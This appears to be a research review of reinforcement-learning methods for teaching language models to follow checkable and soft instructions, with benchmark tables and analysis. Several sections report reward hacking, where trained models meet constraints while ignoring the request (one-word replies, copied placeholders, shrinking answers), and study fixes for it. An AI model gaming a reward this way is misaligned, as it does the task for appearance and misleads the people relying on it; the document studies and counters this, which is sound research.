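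Adding instructions to a problem gives better evidence that following instructions and solving problems can conflict. On MathIF, the added instructions lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 59.8% to 36.4%, but that of Qwen3-32B only from 72.6% to 70.0%. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) examined 50 failures of this general kind by hand and found that faulty reasoning was one of the two main causes. So following instructions can make a problem harder for some models, even if training on problems doesn't necessarily make them worse at following instructions.

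### Trying to restore obedience

In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) tried to improve reasoning models' instruction following without using a stronger model as a grader. They used code to check hard constraints, such as producing valid JSON (a structured data format). For soft constraints, such as imitating an author's style, they trained a small grader on the model's own replies.

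Suppose the request is "Write a birthday message" and the added constraint is "Sound like a pirate". The model answers once with the constraint and once without it. The first reply is automatically labelled as following the constraint and the second as not following it, so no person has to label them. The labels can be wrong. For example, if the constraint is to be cheerful, the model may be cheerful without being asked. This should happen less often with unusual constraints.

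Each request has up to five constraints, and the model also trains on easier versions with only the first one, two, three or four. The reward is the average score over the constraints, so a reply that meets three out of five earns partial reward. Ren and colleagues mixed these requests with 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions, where the reward depended on whether the answer was correct.

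For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the IFEval score rose from 61.7% to 71.7%. Accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.9% on AIME 2024 and from 38.7% to 36.0% on AIME 2025. Each drop is equivalent to less than one problem out of 30. The average over six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0%. The IFEval score reached only 67.5% without the code checks and 67.7% without the easier versions.

The same researchers tested more models in *Instructions are all you need* (2025). One of their tests was MultiChallenge, which uses conversations with several turns and constraints that differ from those in training.

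| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | MultiChallenge before | MultiChallenge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7% | 71.7% | 13.9% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.9% | 83.7% | 17.2% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.8% | 83.0% | 16.2% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.9% | 78.9% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

The method only partly avoids the trade-off between instruction following and reasoning. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that some general scores fell, and they say that improving one of these abilities often weakens the other. The method also relies partly on a stronger model, because GPT-4o wrote the added constraints.

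It is also unclear whether the method itself preserved mathematical ability, since the models kept practising mathematics throughout. A run without the mathematics and science questions would answer this, and other studies suggest that scores could either fall or rise. Wei and colleagues found that training only on instructions after mathematics sharply lowered mathematics scores. But *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained Command R7B on instructions alone, using checklists and a language-model grader, and the model's MATH-500 score rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points.

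Training a model to follow instructions about its reasoning may require more precise corrections. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes a method that finds the first place where a model's reasoning breaks the instruction, corrects that passage, and trains the model only on the correction. For example, if the user asks for reasoning in French and the model switches to English in its fourth sentence, the training targets only that switch. The paper reports that models follow these instructions better than with GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on whole answers, with little loss on other tasks.

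## Does training on checkable constraints teach instruction following?

Suppose a shop asks a model to write a warm message to a customer whose parcel is two weeks late, using at most 80 words and including the word "refund". The word limit and the required word are hard constraints, because a program can check them. Warmth is a soft constraint, because a person or another model has to judge it. The program also can't check whether the message deals with the late parcel at all.

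The table gives the reward for three possible replies if it is the share of hard constraints met.

| Reply | At most 80 words | Contains "refund" | Warm and helpful | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good message of 70 words | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| "Refund." | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| A good message of 95 words | No | Yes | Yes | 0.5 |

If these three replies formed a group, GRPO would give the first two an advantage of +0.71 and the third −1.41. Training would reinforce the one-word reply as strongly as the best reply, even though the program checked both constraints correctly.

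Such training might still teach the model a general habit of doing what the prompt says, and its messages might become warmer even though nothing rewards warmth. It might instead teach the model to neglect whatever the program doesn't check.

### From familiar constraints to new ones

IFEval, the most common test of checkable constraints, has about 500 prompts built from 25 constraint templates, such as word limits and required keywords. By 2025, even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argue that most models had overfitted to these templates. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

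Low scores on IFBench may reflect difficulty rather than overfitting, because its constraints were deliberately chosen to be hard. An experiment that varied the number ranges in the training constraints gives better evidence of overfitting. Models trained on ranges separate from the test's, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's own ranges. Training on wider ranges that included the test's values worked about as well or better.

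For their main training recipe, Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more constraints, called IFTrain, none of which appear in IFBench. They combined these with IFEval's 25 templates and attached several at a time to ordinary prompts, avoiding constraints that contradicted each other. They then trained with GRPO, rewarding each answer for the constraints it met. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two.

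The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, trained from a version already tuned on preferences. The run in the last column also used a reward model.

| Test | Before | Constraints only | Constraints and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% | 86.1% |
| IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% | 30% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5% | 21.3% | 31.6% |
| GSM8K | 84.3% | 83.2% | – |
| MMLU | 68.7% | 66.4% | – |

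The 19.1-point gain on IFBench shows that the model learned more than a fixed list of constraints. However, the researchers designed the training constraints to practise skills such as counting, copying and formatting, which IFBench also tests. The transfer is therefore between related skills and provides little evidence about warmth.

The 12.2-point fall on AlpacaEval 2 suggests that replies became less helpful. In one example, the prompt posed a mathematics problem about a flower shop and required the reply to meet a minimum length and include several keywords. The trained model ignored the problem and repeated the keywords over and over.

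To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. A reply that earns any reward for its constraints gains a point if the reward model scores it above a threshold and loses half a point otherwise. This nearly restored the AlpacaEval 2 score, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 to 4.5 points. Shorter training may explain part of that drop, since the run lasted only 1,100 steps.

### Are hard constraints enough?

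Developers often add soft constraints to the training data, hoping that more variety will produce a more general skill. In *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that accurate rewards matter more. They trained models on hard constraints only, soft constraints only or both, using VerInstruct, a set of about 22,000 prompts from *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025). Code checked the hard constraints, Qwen3-32B judged the soft ones, and a reply earned a reward only if it met every constraint.

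Three of their five tests (IFEval, IFBench and Multi-IF, which uses multi-turn conversations in several languages) contain only hard constraints. The other two, CFBench and FollowBench, also contain soft ones. The table averages the scores within each group.

| Starting model | Constraints in the tests | Before | Trained on hard | Trained on soft | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hard | 50.8% | 57.1% | 53.4% | 55.4% |
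| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hard and soft | 52.7% | 59.0% | 57.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Hard | 59.9% | 62.8% | 60.0% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Hard and soft | 65.0% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hard | 60.2% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hard and soft | 61.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Hard | 45.3% | 52.3% | 48.1% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Hard and soft | 33.7% | 37.8% | 38.1% | 39.3% |

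In Zeng and colleagues' results, training on hard constraints alone did about as well as training on a mixture of hard and soft constraints, although their abstract says it consistently did better. Averaged over all five tests, hard constraints alone scored higher than the mixture with two models and lower with the other two, never by more than 0.6 points. On CFBench, they never scored higher than the mixture. They did beat soft constraints alone on the five-test average for all four models, by 0.8 to 2.7 points.

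Still, training on hard constraints alone raised scores on the tests that include soft ones by 1.3 to 6.3 points. Those scores don't separate the two kinds, so some of the gain may come from the hard constraints in the tests.

### How much do the judges miss?

To measure how reliable the graders were, Zeng and colleagues had three experts label 200 replies, half from tasks with hard constraints and half from tasks with soft ones. The table shows what share of the replies with violations each grader caught. The models judged all the constraints in a prompt at once, except in the last row.

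| Grader | Hard constraints | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 44.1% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, one constraint at a time | 59.3% | 54.7% |

Qwen3-32B, the judge used in training, missed 79.1% of the replies that broke a soft constraint. With that false-positive rate, its J can't exceed 0.21 even if it never rejects a good reply. Judging one constraint at a time raises that limit to 0.55. The exact figures are uncertain because they are based only on the replies with violations, at most 100 of each kind. The rule checker also missed nearly a fifth of the violations that the experts saw, so even "at most 80 words" can be disputed, for example over whether "two-week" is one word or two.

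Zeng and colleagues also report that training on soft constraints produced rewards about 4% higher than training on hard ones, but test scores about 2% lower. They take this as a sign that the model exploited the judge. But a lenient judge gives higher rewards from the start, even if the model hasn't learned to exploit it.

A better test of their explanation makes the code checks as lenient as the judge. They trained on hard constraints again but, with probability p, gave a reply full reward regardless of the code's verdict. If the code is otherwise correct, this makes J equal to 1 − p. Performance held up at a p of 10% but fell at higher values. When they chose p to match the judge's extra misses, IFEval scores were within about half a point of those from soft-only training. This suggests that grading errors cause much of the gap between hard-only and soft-only training, at least on IFEval.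 Since IFEval has no soft constraints, it is weaker evidence about the value of variety.

Their test of variety is less convincing. They increased the number of constraints per prompt and found that the benefit soon levelled off. But with an all-or-nothing reward, more constraints also make success rarer. A model that meets each constraint 80% of the time, independently, meets all six in only 26% of its replies. Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded each constraint separately, which may be why they found that more constraints per prompt helped. They also tested variety directly by changing the number of constraint types, and found that more types improved transfer.

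Zeng and colleagues attribute the transfer from hard to soft constraints to a general skill that the model internalizes. Training on hard constraints shifted the model's attention from the constraints to the rest of the request, while training on soft constraints shifted it the other way. However, *When Thinking Fails* links lower attention to constraints with worse compliance, so attention alone is a poor measure of the skill. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no quantitative measure of the skill.

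### What the data refinement changed

The proposed method first trains briefly on the mixed data and discards every prompt whose replies never earn a reward. It then allows at most one soft constraint in each remaining prompt, because the judge makes more mistakes when evaluating several. The table gives the average over the same five tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
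|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 62.0% |
| Original mixture | 57.3% | 65.0% |
| Impossible prompts removed | 62.7% | – |
| Impossible prompts removed, at most one soft constraint | 64.8% | 70.6% |

For the 7B model, removing prompts that never earned a reward added 5.4 points to the result with the original mixture. Limiting soft constraints to reduce the judge's errors added another 2.1. Removing a prompt that really is impossible mainly helps by avoiding groups that produce no update, much like dynamic sampling in *DAPO*. Zeng and colleagues say that removing prompts also makes the reward more precise, but a reward of 0 is already correct for an impossible prompt.

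The best models in the paper therefore still trained on some soft constraints. A run that removed impossible prompts from the hard-only data would show whether those constraints added anything, but the researchers don't report one. With the 32B model, each training step took 58% less time on the refined data than on the mixture, because the judge had less to do.

The claim that this method avoids damage caused by earlier training needs correcting. Zeng and colleagues compare their 7B model's 92.3% on GSM8K with 15.3% for a Qwen model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained, and describe a loss of 76.8 points. But Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the low score to starting from a base model without any instruction tuning. Their Tülu model, which was already instruction-tuned, lost only 1.1 points.

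### Code and a reasoning judge

Peng and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the same data. They built VerInstruct by having a model write constraints that existing answers already satisfied, which produces few unrealistic requests. Prompts average 6.2 constraints, and 77.7% of all constraints are soft. Their method, VERIF, uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check everything else. The reward is the average of the two results.

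They trained the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 with the full method and several alternatives.

| Grading during training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints only | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73% |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59% |
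| Code and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 76.9% | 48.5% | 71% |
| Code and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77.1% | 49.0% | 72% |

The full method also improved performance on tasks outside the training data. Although that data contains only single requests in English, the model improved on Multi-IF, which uses longer conversations in several languages. Its score on SysBench, which tests whether a model obeys standing instructions from a developer, rose from 33.2% to 54.7%. Its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, whereas the score of Pyatkin and colleagues' model had fallen on that test. However, Pyatkin and colleagues' model started from a much higher score, and the score of a reasoning model that Peng and colleagues trained in the same way fell slightly, from 16.6% to 15.5%.

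Better judging explains only part of the disagreement with Zeng and colleagues. On IFEval, using QwQ-32B as the judge led to a score 7.6 points higher than using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. IFEval has only hard constraints, which code checked in both runs, but the judge supplied half of the reward, so its errors may have obscured the signal from the code. On FollowBench, the untrained 7B judge brought no gain, while QwQ-32B raised the score from 62.0% to 68.6%.

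On CFBench, by contrast, even weak judges helped. All the runs with a judge scored between 70% and 73%, while the run with code alone fell below the starting score. The wide gap between judging and not judging can't come from QwQ-32B's quality, and Zeng and colleagues' measurements suggest that it catches only somewhat more violations than the judge they used. (A language model also grades CFBench and may share the training judges' leniency.)

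A more likely explanation is the content of the prompts. Zeng and colleagues' hard-only data contained no soft constraints. In Peng and colleagues' code-only run, the prompts apparently kept their soft constraints, but nothing rewarded the model for following them. If a prompt asks for warmth and cold replies get the same reward as warm ones, the model learns that it can ignore the request. The same number of correct code checks could then either help or harm soft instruction following, depending on what else is in the prompt.

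Developers have other ways to include soft constraints. *STAIF* (2026) trains on them separately, using preferences for soft constraints and verifiable rewards for hard ones. Checklist training in *Soft-SVeRL* substantially improved IFEval scores without any code checks. *MDP-GRPO* (2026), which relies on code, notes that adding style constraints would bring back the judge's bias.

### Constraints met, request ignored

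Zeng and Peng and their colleagues mainly measured whether replies met constraints. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* separately measures whether replies answered the request. In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reply to a request scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the researchers added that the reply must include exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the quality score fell to 2.00. IFBench would count this second reply as a success because it meets the constraint.

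The researchers trained three models on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraint data, about 95,000 prompts. They trained two of the models both with and without reasoning before the answer, giving five settings. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of replies to IFBench. The last column counts improvements on nine measures from three other tests, which use rubrics and cover more than checkable constraints.

| Training | IFBench constraints met | Reply quality, 1 to 10 | Rubric measures improved |
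|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 27.0% | 4.51 | – |
| Constraint reward | 44.9% | 2.96 | 14 of 45 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 | 40 of 45 |

With the ordinary constraint reward, the models met far more constraints but gave much worse replies. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where the model had learned to meet a constraint it previously failed. This loss may partly reflect the difficulty of meeting the constraint, but quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training and didn't have to change its replies to meet them.

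Quality fell most for constraints on individual words, which were initially the most difficult for the models. For example, when asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, a trained model replied only "config". Its replies to such prompts had become much shorter, because a short reply is the easiest way to avoid repeating a word.

The 14 improvements were unevenly spread. The two settings with reasoning account for nine of 18 possible improvements, while the three without it account for only five of 27. Reasoning may make it easier to find a proper answer that also meets the constraint. Four of the 14 concern output format, which is closest to what the training rewarded. Scores for usefulness and for word-use constraints fell in all five settings. (The count treats small and large changes alike, and some of them are smaller than the variation between repeated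 tests.)

*LIFT* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in Qwen2.5-7B trained on IFTrain. The model's median answer shrank from 114 words to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of its answers were under 30 words and still earned high rewards.

J helps explain how this happens. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are helpful and meet the constraints, while 40 others meet them only because they have almost no content. Code accepts all 20 good replies and 40 of the remaining 80, so as a test of good replies it has a false-positive rate of 50% and a J of 0.5. Random errors at that rate would only slow training, but these errors all favour short replies, so the model can earn more reward by writing less, as Egashira and colleagues' models did by writing "python".

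### Rewarding the answer as well

CALIF, the correction in the third row of the table, comes from Bayes' rule. For a reply y, a request x and constraints c,

log P(y | x, c) = log P(c | y, x) + log P(y | x) + constant

The first term on the right concerns whether the reply meets the constraints, which code can check. The second term, which the ordinary reward leaves out, is the probability of the reply given the request alone. In the late parcel example, "Refund." is an unlikely reply to the request alone.

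Rewarding high probability alone doesn't work. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained this way, its replies grew from an average of 485 tokens to 1,677 and became repetitive, because repeated text is easy to predict. Their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

CALIF instead sets two limits for each prompt. Before training, the starting model writes one reply to the request with the constraints and one to the request alone. The lower limit is the first reply's average log-probability per token, and the upper limit is the second's, both calculated given the request alone. Suppose the limits for the shop's request are −1.5 and −0.9, and three replies meet both hard constraints.

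| Reply | Average log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund." | −6.0 | 1.0 |
| A helpful message | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| The same apology and the word "refund", many times | −0.4 | 0 |

GRPO magnifies a bonus as small as 0.1 once the model reliably meets the constraints. If all eight replies in a group pass the checks and four get the bonus, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.05. Dividing by it gives the four with the bonus an advantage of +1 and the others −1. This may be why the method worked with bonuses anywhere from 0.001 to 1.

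Both limits are necessary. Quality in the same model fell to 2.16 without the lower limit and to 3.51 without the upper one. A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute. When it kept quality at 3.98, the share of constraints met rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 28.8% under CALIF.

CALIF still loses more than half of the ordinary method's gain on IFBench constraints. It checks only whether the starting model might plausibly have written a reply in response to the request, not whether the reply is true or useful. If the starting model answers badly, the limits will favour bad answers.

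Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, test instruction following more directly by asking a language model whether the reply fulfils the user's intent. They call this IntentCheck, and they reward a reply only if it passes this check and also satisfies the constraints. They also adjust the difficulty of the prompts by adding constraints until another model succeeds on only some attempts.

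Guo and colleagues detect reward hacking with trap prompts that do not affect the reward. One asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets and gives <<title>> as an example. A model that copies the example instead of writing a title is counted as hacking. Training with scripts alone raised the rate of hacking on these prompts to as much as 65.7%. They report that IntentCheck reduced the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%, while a KL penalty did not prevent the problem.

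The complete method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 72.6% to 83.7% on IFEval and from 52.0% to 56.1% on FollowBench. A run without IntentCheck scored 90.0% on IFEval but had a high hacking rate. The traps used to measure hacking detect only four known tricks, such as copied placeholders and empty lists, so a low rate doesn't guarantee helpful replies.

IntentCheck needs a judge for every reply, and judges have their own weaknesses, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with rubrics. CALIF needs only the copy of the starting model that training with a KL penalty already uses. Its researchers compared it with a bonus based on a 30-billion-parameter judge. Training with the judge's bonus produced slightly better replies, but CALIF scored higher on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 and on 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B with reasoning. These measures include the rubric tests. No study compares CALIF and IntentCheck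 in the same training run.

### When is a partial reward safe?

Zeng and colleagues' models improved after training on hard constraints alone, while the models trained on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints often stopped answering the request. The checking code was mostly accurate in both cases, so its precision can't explain the difference.

The origin of the constraints may explain part of it. VerInstruct takes its length limits from the lengths of real answers, so a one-word reply would probably fail many of them. Many of Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints are artificial, such as limits on repeated words, and a reply that says almost nothing can easily satisfy these. If constraints are hard to meet without answering the question, checking them precisely also indirectly rewards answering it. Nobody has tested this by training the same model on both kinds of constraint and measuring the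 quality of its replies.

Zeng and colleagues offer only limited evidence on quality. On WritingBench, a test of writing, their refined method raised the 7B model's score from 5.9 to 6.0, so the training did no obvious damage to its writing. They did not report a score for training on hard constraints alone, and the refined data also included soft constraints.

Constraint scores can't show whether training teaches instruction following, because they rise both when a model learns to fit a good answer within the constraints and when it stops answering the request. To distinguish these cases, a developer can remove the constraints from the prompt and have a judge rate how well the reply answers the rest. When Pyatkin and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1 as the judge, it rated the replies from before training higher on both IFEval and IFBench.
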